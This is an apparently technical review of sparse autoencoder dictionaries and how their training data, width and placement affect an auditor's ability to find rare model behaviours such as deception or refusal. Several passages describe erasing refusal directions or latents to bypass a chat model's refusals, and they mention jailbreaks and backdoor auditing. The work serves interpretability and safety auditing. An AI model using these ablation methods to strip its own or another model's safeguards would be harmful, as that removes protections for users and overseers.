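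One way to close the gap is to train a wider dictionary. Lowering the threshold to one in 100 million takes about 100 million live latents. If 65 percent of latents are dead, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary, the new dictionary needs about 286 million in total. Templeton and colleagues expect training data to grow in proportion to the number of features learned, and compute to grow with the number of latents times the amount of data. Latents and data would each increase about 8.3 times, so the run would take roughly 70 times as much compute as the largest Sonnet dictionary.

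Reducing the number of dead latents would lower the threshold. If 7 percent were dead, the share that Gao and colleagues reached, the existing 34 million latents would include 31 million live ones and the threshold would be about 3 in 100 million. That would still leave a threefold gap.

Oversampling takes far fewer resources than widening the dictionary. The auditor adds text to the training corpus until the concept is common enough to get a latent at the existing dictionary size. In a hypothetical corpus of 10 billion tokens, the concept appears 100 times and needs about 830 appearances. If each of the 730 additional mentions comes in a 100-token passage, the added text is 73,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of one percent of the corpus. For a concept ten times rarer, the wider dictionary would need a billion live latents, while oversampling would need about 820 passages instead of 730.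 But the auditor has to know which concept to add text about, whereas a wider dictionary might reveal one that nobody thought to look for.

These estimates rest on several assumptions:

- The relation continues to hold well beyond 12 million live latents, the most that Templeton and colleagues tested.
- The added passages produce the same activations as natural mentions, and are varied enough that the dictionary learns the concept and not the style of the passages.
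- The concept is about as strong in the activations as the names in the study.
- Its frequency can be counted in the first place.

The last two are hardest to defend for a mechanism such as a model's own deception, which has no name to search for. Nobody knows how often the relevant feature is active while the model processes the training corpus, which is the frequency that would matter.

### Where additional latents go

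The estimate for the wider dictionary also depends on what the additional latents are used for. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of allocating latents to features. In the simplest version, each feature is either present at a fixed strength or absent, and feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$. An input containing the feature costs 1 if the feature has no latent. If it has one, the only cost is the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore saves

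$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

on average. The saving depends only on frequency, so the best dictionary with $N$ latents gives one to each of the $N$ most frequent features. How dangerous a feature is, or how much it affects the model's output, does not enter the calculation.

Some features, however, have more than one dimension. A model might arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a dictionary can cover with a few latents or with many that each cover a shorter arc. When Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points from a circle, adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until dozens shared the circle. On spheres of higher dimension, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. If common features can absorb latents like this, widening the dictionary may do little for rare ones. In one simulation where only the most common feature could absorb latents this way, a dictionary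 with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in language models depends on two exponents. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on a single feature fall as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it. If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the share of latents that represent a new feature shrinks toward zero.

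The Sonnet results do not show which of the two cases holds. By the same equations, the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the first case and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the second. A threshold near $1/N$ fits both, as long as the smaller exponent is close to zero. The estimate of 100 million live latents would be reasonably accurate in either case, but in the second, most of the new latents would subdivide common features.

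Michaud and colleagues do not settle the question, though some of their evidence is reassuring. When they let the points vary in distance from the center, as they would if a feature occurred at different strengths, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. They also found that some of Google's dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 10 to 100 latents that pointed almost exactly the same way as another latent. In the one dictionary they examined closely, one latent in each such pair was dead.

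In the larger Sonnet dictionaries, the additional latents represented both new concepts and finer versions of old ones. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A group of latents about earthquakes appeared in the two larger dictionaries but had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a similar ordering by frequency from a different starting point. They assume that every activation vector is an exact weighted sum of a few "atomic features", drawn from a fixed set of $M$, with at most $K$ active on any input. The prevalence $p_i$ of an atom is the probability that it is active on an input from the training corpus. With the atoms sorted from most to least prevalent, the tail mass is the total prevalence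 of everything after the first $m$:

$$T(m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_{(j)}$$

Their recovery principle concerns a dictionary with $m$ latents, where $m$ can be much smaller than $M$. It guarantees a close match for atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i\ \ge\ C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$.

The proof compares a well-trained dictionary with one that copies the $m$ most prevalent atoms. The copying dictionary makes errors only on inputs that contain some other atom, so its average error is at most a constant times $T(m)$. A well-trained dictionary cannot do much worse. If it lacked an atom far more prevalent than the whole tail, its errors on that atom alone would exceed this limit. The hard part is showing that the dictionary cannot reconstruct the missing atom accurately by combining unrelated latents.

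The theorem assumes that the dictionary uses the correct sparsity $K$ and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss. It also assumes that the atoms' directions differ enough that a mixture of a few atoms can be broken down in only one way, that the atoms' strengths vary, and that each atom appears reasonably often without any given other atom. Real features break the last condition, since a feature for the word "short" never appears without the one for words beginning with S. Peng and colleagues prove a second version for a simple kind of hierarchy, in which a narrow feature always appears with a broader one.

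The guarantee is weak in practice. If prevalence falls with rank $i$ as $i^{-s}$, with $s>1$, the guarantee covers on the order of $m^{1-1/s}$ atoms, where $m$ is the number of latents. For $s=2$ and 10,000 latents, that is about 100 atoms, times an unknown constant. Under Zipf's law, where $s=1$, the formula doesn't guarantee that the number of covered atoms grows with $m$. In simulations, trained dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

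The theorem guarantees that the prevalent atoms have matching latents. Since $m$ latents can match at most $m$ of the $M$ atoms, at least $M-m$ atoms have none, and these are mostly rare if the most prevalent atoms take most of the latents. Prevalence depends on the training corpus, so an atom involved in the model's own deception would rank low if the corpus seldom activates it, even if it is often active in deployment. A corpus that activates the atom more often could raise its rank, which is why oversampling should help it get a latent.

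Some rare atoms are partly visible because a small dictionary can save space by giving one latent to two atoms that often occur together. In a dictionary with 4,096 latents, Peng and colleagues found a latent that fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise. A dictionary with 131,072 latents had a separate latent for each. An auditor who saw only the smaller dictionary would probably have dismissed the shared latent as noise.

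### Tests on two embedding models

If the theory is right, the prevalent features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, and dictionaries trained on different text should share the features prevalent in both. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, mainly for search. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts and counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

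In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of latents for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. In those with 32,768 latents, the shares were 48.5 and 38.9 percent, even though there were only two larger dictionaries to match. More prevalent latents were more likely to persist. In the dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92 percent of the time.

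The test of the second prediction used dictionaries with 16,384 latents, each trained on one of five collections of text. One pair of collections separated sources based on Wikipedia from the rest. Between 26 and 59 percent of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. Principal components matched far less often, with a median of 1 percent and a maximum of 15 percent. So the overlap between dictionaries probably reflects something about the model and not just similarity between the texts.

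The unmatched latents are more worrying for an auditor. At least 41 percent of a dictionary's latents had no close counterpart when the training text changed. Random starting points explain some of this mismatch. Two Gemini dictionaries of size 32,768 trained on the same data shared only 54.5 percent of their latents, compared with 87 percent at size 4,096. Peng and colleagues did not separate the effects of text and starting point at the dictionary size they used to compare texts.

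These results support an ordering by prevalence, but they come from models that produce one vector per text. Dictionaries for auditing usually take as input a vector for every token, from the middle of a model that generates text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

### Information spread over several latents

The reconstruction can retain a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. A rule that checks for both latents would find New York City, but someone has to think of that rule. The boroughs without latents may be recoverable in the same way.

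Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, automated a search of this kind for image models. Their method starts with images that people have labelled for a concept and picks the latent that best matches the labels. It sets aside the images that this latent covers and repeats the search on the rest until another latent no longer improves the match. These groups of latents consistently matched the labels better than any single latent did. The method counts a concept as present when any latent in the group fires, so it suits a concept divided among several narrow latents. It would not find New York City from two broad latents that have to fire together.

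Klotz and colleagues also tested pairs of images that differed in exactly one attribute. Wider dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. They recommend moderate sizes, which is a reason to be cautious about widening the dictionary whenever a concept lacks a latent.

Information spread across several latents is much more useful to an auditor who already has labelled examples than to one who is browsing latent labels to find out what a model might be doing. If a model represented a lie through one latent for knowing a fact and another for stating the opposite, neither label would mention deception, and both latents would often fire on harmless text.

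The test would have counted a borough as missing if its latent was the sixth most active on the prompt or had a vague label. It could also have counted a borough as present because of a misleading label. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after the examples that activate them most, because the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent usually fires on something other than the bridge. The 60 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate of how many boroughs an auditor could find by reading labels.

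### Rare for the dictionary or rare for the model

The frequency threshold has two possible explanations. The dictionary's training data may have contained too few examples of a rare concept, or Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining data may have contained too few for the model to form a clear direction for it. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they trained the dictionaries on a mixture of text very similar to the pretraining data, so the same concepts were rare in both.

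More text can help a dictionary learn a direction that exists in the model, but if the direction doesn't exist, neither more text nor more latents will produce a faithful latent for it.

Evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an informal experiment on the same Claude 3 Sonnet. The team looked for latents specific to biological weapons and found few in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data. Afterwards, the most useful latent for recognizing harmful prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to text about the spread of viral particles. The language model was the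 same throughout, so the change must have come from how the dictionary was trained.

This experiment is the most direct support for oversampling, though Anthropic does not report how much text it added or how many new latents resulted. The experiment also concerned a topic the model reads about rather than a behavior. Comparing how well dictionaries trained on web text and on chat data capture refusal is a closer test of behavior.

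*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. At every stage of pretraining, how well a simple linear map could capture a relation was highly correlated with how often the two names appeared together in the pretraining data. Some of the rarest concepts in the Sonnet study may therefore have had no clean direction in the model for a dictionary to find.

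A behavior that a model acquires in later training could be easier to capture in a latent. Fine-tuning might make the behavior frequent and well represented in the model, even if web text almost never activates it. The main obstacle would then be the corpus used to train the dictionary, which an auditor can change.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a procedure for oversampling. They started with a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2B and about 9,200 tokens of physics text. They used this text to search a general web corpus for similar material, then continued training the dictionary on the 13.9 million tokens they found. Without any additional latents, the specialized dictionary covered a much higher share of the rare words in physics papers than a dictionary trained further on the whole corpus.

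They suggest deception as a possible application, but their experiments covered physics, toxic language and gender bias. For deception, the search step would return text that discusses lying or contains other people's lies. Such text may not activate the features behind a model's own deception.

### Learning rare features faster

Rare features can also go missing when a dictionary has room for them. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries with enough latents for every direction still missed most of the rare ones. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the speed of learning.

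A latent's direction improves only on inputs where the latent is active. If a feature is active with probability $\rho$, the average correction to its direction is proportional to $\rho$. The direction for a feature that appears once in 100 million tokens therefore improves a thousand times more slowly than an equally inaccurate direction for a feature that appears once in 100,000. Under Zipf's law with 16,384 features, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest to remove the same share of its error. Most pipelines use the Adam optimizer, which adjusts its step sizes automatically. In a simplified analysis, this reduces the minimum ratio to its square root, 128.

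Their alternative, BeFOND, rescales the corrections to cancel the effect of frequency. Vafaii and colleagues prove that BeFOND then learns rare and common features at the same rate, if the activation statistics it expects match those in the current batch. BeFOND also has no encoder. It determines which latents are active over repeated rounds in which latents with overlapping directions suppress one another.

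BeFOND was tested on synthetic data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, using the same number of latents. It recovered the true directions better than the standard designs it was compared with, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU. It also had fewer combined misses and false alarms when detecting whether the least frequent quarter of the features were active. Part of the apparent frequency threshold in ordinary dictionaries may therefore come from how they are trained.

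BeFOND's results on a real model are also promising. Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries with 524,288 latents on Gemma-2-2B activations from 50 million tokens. A classifier using a single BeFOND latent averaged 78.9 percent accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4 percent for the best standard design trained on the same amount of data. BeFOND matched Google's published dictionary of the same size after about 6 million tokens, whereas Google used 8 billion. The tasks were not sorted by how rare their concepts are, so the advantage on rare features has been shown only on synthetic data. BeFOND's repeated rounds also require more compute per token.

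Faster learning would not remove the need for a wide dictionary because, unlike the dictionary in the synthetic test, one for a large language model does not have a latent available for every feature.

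## The refusal direction under web text and under chat data

The Claude 3 Sonnet study tested names, which are easy to count in a corpus. Behaviors are harder to test because researchers rarely know which direction a dictionary should contain. Refusal is one of the few exceptions. Chat models learn during fine-tuning to decline harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that controls whether they do. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) checked how well two dictionaries captured that direction. Because the dictionaries differed only in their training text, this is the clearest test so far of how much the training corpus matters.

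### How the refusal direction is computed

Researchers run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and record the activation at the last token before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r=\bar x_{\text{harmful}}-\bar x_{\text{harmless}}$$

Anything the two sets share, such as the chat format, cancels out. As Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Feature Drift*, erasing this direction stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. So researchers can find $r$ without any dictionary, and they know the model uses it. But the average difference also includes the topic of harm, so a good dictionary might reasonably split $r$ among a few latents.

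Kissane and colleagues used 64 pairs of instructions. They passed the activations through each dictionary and took the difference between the average reconstructions. The decoder is linear and its bias cancels, so this difference is a sum over latents:

$$\hat r=\sum_i \Delta_i\,d_i,\qquad \Delta_i=\bar z_{i,\text{harmful}}-\bar z_{i,\text{harmless}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta_i$ is how much more strongly the latent fires on harmful instructions. Comparing $\hat r$ with $r$ shows how much of the refusal direction the dictionary keeps, and the individual $\Delta_i$ show which latents represent it.

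### One chat latent against 32 web-text latents

Both dictionaries were trained on the residual stream near the middle of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model with 24 layers. They had 32,768 latents each and identical hyperparameters. One was trained on 400 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly web text, and the other on 400 million tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of user conversations with many chatbots. Kissane and colleagues put both corpora into Qwen's chat format, so each Pile document looked like a message from a user. The Pile dictionary's training data therefore contained the format's special markers many times, but seldom after a harmful request.

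The standard scores show a moderate advantage for whichever dictionary trained on the kind of text being tested:

| Training text | Test text | Active latents per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 75.4% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |

The two dictionaries differed much more on refusal than in this table, where the Pile dictionary explains just six points less variance. An auditor who saw only the table might therefore accept the Pile dictionary for a chat model. Kissane and colleagues ranked each dictionary's latents by the size of $\Delta_i$, took the top $k$, and fitted new weights so that their weighted sum was as close to $r$ as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to approximate $r$ better than one latent from the LMSYS dictionary.

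Geometry helps explain a ratio like this. If a combination of latents has a cosine similarity of $c$ with $r$, then even at its best scale it misses $1-c^2$ of the squared length of $r$. When latents are orthogonal to each other, their squared cosines add up. For example, a hypothetical latent with a cosine of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the squared length of $r$, as much as 25 orthogonal latents with cosines of 0.1 do together. An auditor reading the labels of those 25 would have little reason to connect any of them with refusal.

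The top three latents in each dictionary are consistent with this. In the LMSYS dictionary, two fired more on harmful instructions. Both responded to the format markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal, and for one of them the request often involved sexual content. The third responded to the end of harmless instructions. The Pile dictionary also had a latent for the end of harmless instructions. Of its other two, one responded to markers that often came after a chatbot's reply, and the other to line breaks in text that was often about chemistry. Kissane and colleagues call their reading of these latents shallow.

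They also tested whether the model uses the latents. For each dictionary they took the latent whose direction $d$ was closest to $r$ and erased that direction from every activation $x$, at every token and layer:

$$x \leftarrow x-(x\cdot d)\,d$$

On 100 harmful instructions, erasing the LMSYS latent bypassed refusals more often than erasing the Pile latent, and slightly more often than erasing $r$. The Pile latent fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared, so it seems to represent mentions of harm rather than requests for it. Kissane and colleagues read some of the answers to check that the model still wrote sensible text, but they did not measure whether the edit damaged its other abilities.

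Their explanation is that harmful text is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so a dictionary of this size gains little by giving those instructions a latent. This matches the link in Claude 3 Sonnet between how often a concept appears and whether it has a latent. A dictionary trained only on the users' side of the LMSYS conversations, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did. So the kind of text mattered more than the amount, and the training data didn't need to include the assistant's refusals.

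### Training text against training model

Training a chat dictionary involves choosing both the text and the model that processes it. To separate the effects of these choices, Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on Qwen's base model, the version before chat fine-tuning, using the same two corpora. They compared all the dictionaries against the chat model's refusal direction.

The dictionary trained on the base model's activations from chat data (LMSYS) reconstructed the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model's activations from web text (the Pile). It also had a latent closer to the refusal direction than any in the other dictionary.

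A model without refusal training can still have a latent for refusal. A base model that reads a chat transcript has to predict what comes after a harmful request, and in these transcripts that is often a refusal. It may therefore represent something very close to the chat model's refusal direction whenever a refusal is likely to come next.

This result may not hold for other models. Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries transfer from base to chat models with unusually little loss in the Qwen2.5 family, and they suggest that Qwen's base models had already trained on a lot of conversation. If that is also true of Qwen1.5, the base model in this experiment was already partly a chat model, and the choice between base and chat could matter more in other models. Kissane and colleagues cite a report by McGrath on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, in which switching to either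 a non-chat model or non-chat text made the latents less useful.

### Whether the result has held

Kissane and colleagues called their post an interim report. They studied one very small model and trained only one dictionary per corpus, so a second run might have given a ratio other than 32 to 1. They used an older dictionary design with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, though, and Paulo and Belrose found that such dictionaries vary less between random starting points than TopK dictionaries do. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on a larger model, but later work covers parts of it.

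Galichin and colleagues tested the web-text side of this comparison on Gemma-2-2B, with a TopK dictionary of 65,536 latents trained on 2 billion tokens of web text. The refusal direction was again spread across many latents. One latent reached a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it, eight together reached 0.30, and 64 together reached 0.51, which misses about 74 percent of its squared length. So neither a newer design nor twice the width fixed the problem. The researchers did not test refusal with a dictionary trained on chat data, so their experiment can't show whether chat data would fix it.

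The web-text dictionary could still express refusal through a combination of scattered latents. When Galichin and colleagues erased the combination of 64 latents from the chat model, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent, as low as when they erased the refusal direction itself. But they found the right weights by fitting the combination to the known refusal direction, and an auditor looking for an unknown behavior has no known direction to fit the weights to.

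In the largest test of chat data, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. Some prompts were disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on jailbreaks absent from its training data. The best single latent from Gemma Scope, Google's first public dictionaries, did much worse. Google had trained those dictionaries on the chat model's activations, but the activations came from pretraining text formatted as user prompts, much like the Pile text in the Qwen experiment.

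Further training the dictionary on real chat data helped, in line with the 2024 result, but closed only about half the gap to the probe. Training a new dictionary on chat data alone worked about as well. Adding the prompts used to train the probe made no significant difference, although the measurements were noisy.

They also compared probes trained on the dictionaries' reconstructions with a probe trained on the raw activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the reconstruction probe scored 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with the chat-trained one, so training on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the lost information. Its main benefit was probably to gather information the dictionary already had into fewer latents, where someone might find it.

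Training a dictionary on chat-like data also doesn't guarantee a single refusal latent. The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* used dictionaries for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini that were trained on instructions and answers or on text the model had generated. According to Kissane and colleagues, only combinations of latents rivaled the refusal direction in that work.

On balance, the 2024 finding that chat data makes chat behaviors easier to find has held up. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the 32-to-1 ratio comes from a single pair of dictionaries.

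### What recent dictionaries train on

Google changed its practice after these results. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, included tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025). McDougall and colleagues trained the base dictionaries on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data. For the chat versions, they used user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, two open collections of conversations, and replies written by the Gemma models.

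Researchers call replies on-policy when the model under study wrote them. Using on-policy replies may not matter much for refusal, because researchers read the refusal direction before the reply begins. It should matter more for deception, which happens in the model's own replies. No published comparison separates the benefit of on-policy replies from that of chat text in general. McDougall and colleagues ran their evaluations on pretraining text unless they noted otherwise, so their scores provide little evidence about either benefit.

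Many other dictionaries are still trained on general text. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used a sample of a small model's pretraining corpus to train dictionaries for two Qwen3 models. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), was trained on the base model's activations on pretraining documents and then applied to chat versions. It still had a latent for a misaligned persona. It had 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as the Qwen dictionaries, and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 340 times as many. At that scale, general text may be enough to find some behaviors, particularly those that resemble characters in ordinary writing.

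### Searching for more of the right text

Millions of chat examples are easy to collect. For narrower subjects, an auditor can use the search procedure of Muhamed and colleagues, which finds training text from a few seed examples. In their tests, keyword matching worked fairly well on physics papers but poorly on physics questions in another format. Matching passages by meaning, with an embedding model, worked better on both. A third method checks whether a training step on a candidate passage would also reduce the dictionary's error on the seed text. Re-ranking the embedding results this way helped only slightly.

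Their second idea is to change the loss. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over a batch, so it favors common patterns even within the selected text. A tilted loss gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$ and a tilt $t>0$,

$$\tilde L(t)=\frac1t\,\ln\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,tL_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero this becomes the average, and for very large $t$ it becomes the largest loss in the batch. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and the tenth, a rare one, has a loss of 5. The average is 1.4, and the rare example gets a tenth of the weight in each training step. At $t=1$ the tilted loss is 2.85, and the rare example's weight is

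$$\frac{e^5}{9e+e^5}\approx 0.86$$

In the physics experiments, tilting spread the latents further toward rare words, and labels for the resulting latents predicted their activity better. However, tilting also slightly raises the average error and makes the latents less precise for steering the model. The tilted loss gives more weight to whatever is hard to reconstruct, which might be garbled text or a massive activation rather than a rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues did not test for this risk.

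Their main gain comes from search alone, without the tilt. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on a balanced set. They trained the specialized dictionaries on 8 million tokens of Pile text, which the search had found using only five biographies. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession, such as male nurses.

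| Dictionaries | After removing gender latents | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General, full width | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized, full width | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, one eighth of the width | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, one eighth of the width | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4 percent, and one trained on balanced data scored 91.9 percent. At full width, specialization gained 12.5 points, but retraining the classifier reduced this to half a point. In the small dictionaries, the gain was still 31 points after retraining. This would be expected if specialization mainly compensates for a shortage of latents. Dictionaries for large models are probably short of latents too, so the small dictionaries may be the better guide to an audit.

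In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a follow-up to Anthropic's experiment with added text about biological weapons, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on latents to recognize harmful biology prompts. Dictionaries trained with the added text did better on every test set except the one labelled "human". The other sets were synthetic, like the added text, so some of the new latents may have represented the style of synthetic prompts. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, a classifier built on such a dictionary scored 0.96, against 0.90 for one using raw activations, so the new latents were not merely matching English phrases.

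### How far to specialize

At the extreme, a dictionary can be trained on a single subject, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did in *Resurrecting the Salmon* with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. Their dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models explained about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width, and had latents for topics as specific as infectious mononucleosis. They argue that researchers should build a dictionary for each field instead of general ones.

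That would be a problem for an auditor who doesn't know where a model will misbehave. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web text, then continued training the whole dictionary on United Nations debates. The share of variance it explained rose from 69 to 85 percent on the debates but fell from 72 to 52 percent on general text.

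Their alternative leaves the original dictionary unchanged. They train a second, small dictionary of 1,024 latents on the first one's reconstruction error, $x-\hat x$, and add the two outputs together. This raised explained variance to 77 percent on the debates and from 46 to 73 percent on Russian text, with almost no change on general text. An auditor could keep adding small dictionaries as new concerns come up. However, they trained each one on a billion tokens from its domain, and nobody has that much text of a model deceiving people.

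Training on a small corpus can also leave a dictionary's latents unstable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that reconstruction often gets close to its final quality with relatively little data, but the latents need more data to stabilize. In one dictionary design for Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent of latents passed a strict matching test after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent passed after 50 million. A specialized dictionary that continues from a well-trained one should be more stable, but a new latent that appears after a few million tokens might not appear in a second training run.

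### Having to know what to look for

To use any of these methods, someone must choose the text and have some idea of what the dictionary is missing. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance. For known concepts, simpler methods usually do as well or better, as the linear probe did for harmful intent. Enriching the corpus for a known concept therefore improves the dictionary on a concept that an auditor could usually detect just as well without it.

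The refusal experiment offers a partial way out of this circle. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a general collection of conversations that nobody selected for refusals. Kissane and colleagues found the refusal latent just by choosing text from the setting in which the model is used. An auditor could do the same with records of a model working as an agent, without first deciding which kinds of misbehavior to look for. This should work for behaviors that are fairly common in that setting, as refusal is in chat. If a model deceived its users only once in a million conversations, such a corpus would contain very few instances, and the auditor would again have to search with seed examples.

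Five biographies were enough seed text for Muhamed and colleagues, so the number of examples may not be the main obstacle. But they warn that unrepresentative seeds lead to a dictionary that misses the concept. The obvious seeds for deception are lies told on instruction and stories about liars, which may not be representative.

### Latents that belong to the dataset

A more basic objection to choosing the text is that latents should describe the model, not the dataset. If a concept never appears in the dictionary's training text, the dictionary has no latent for it, but the model's feature still exists and better text can reveal it. It is worse when a latent exists only because a pattern is common in the text, since the model doesn't use that pattern and the latent would mislead an auditor. Enriched text could make this problem worse by repeating the same phrases and formats thousands of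 times.

Paulo and Belrose view a dictionary as a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. On that view, some dependence on the dataset is unavoidable, and each latent needs its own evidence that the model uses it. The LMSYS refusal latent has such evidence, because erasing it changed the model's behavior on instructions from a separate benchmark. A latent from a corpus enriched for deception would need similar evidence that erasing it makes the model deceive less in situations very different from the added text.

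## Where the dictionary is attached: a planted backdoor and lies read at different depths

Better training text helps a dictionary learn a feature only if the feature is present in the layer where the dictionary is attached. Kissane and colleagues attached theirs near the middle of Qwen and found a refusal latent there. Another behavior might be clear in one layer and faint or absent in the next, so a dictionary attached to the wrong layer would have little or nothing to learn it from.

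### What each hookpoint carries

Write $x_l$ for one token's residual-stream vector as it enters layer $l$. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are

$$x_l'=x_l+\mathrm{Attn}_l,\qquad x_{l+1}=x_l'+\mathrm{MLP}_l(x_l')$$

A dictionary can read the attention output $\mathrm{Attn}_l$, the MLP output, or the residual stream after both. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries at all three places in every layer of Google's two smaller Gemma 2 models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, it covered only the residual stream, at three layers.

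Suppose the MLP in layer 20 writes a feature, and the MLP in layer 24 uses it and then subtracts it. Some evidence suggests that neurons and attention heads do delete information like this. A residual-stream dictionary could learn the feature at layer 22 but not at layer 16 or 28, even though the feature affected the output. The MLP output would contain the feature at layer 20, where the model writes it, but not at layer 21, where the feature is just passing through.

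A new feature makes up a larger share of an MLP or attention output than of the residual stream, which is an advantage of attaching the dictionary there. If the feature has length 5, the MLP output length 20 and the residual stream length 100, the feature accounts for about 6 percent of the squared length of the MLP output but only 0.25 percent of the residual stream's. But the auditor has to pick the right layer almost exactly.

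Scores from different hookpoints are also hard to compare. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, the model's text predictions consistently worsened more for the residual stream than for MLP and attention outputs, although the fraction of variance unexplained was about the same. They suggest this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention output is a small part of it. PC1's share of the variance also changes with depth, which makes reconstruction scores from different layers even less comparable.

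### How long a feature lasts

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, measured how features persist across layers by training a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model at once. Each latent had one activation per token but a separate decoder vector for every layer, and the length of that vector showed how strongly the feature was present there. In a random sample of 50 latents, most peaked at one layer and weakened before and after it. Some faded abruptly, but many kept a substantial length across most of the model. The direction of a latent's decoder vector drifted from layer to layer even where the vector stayed long.

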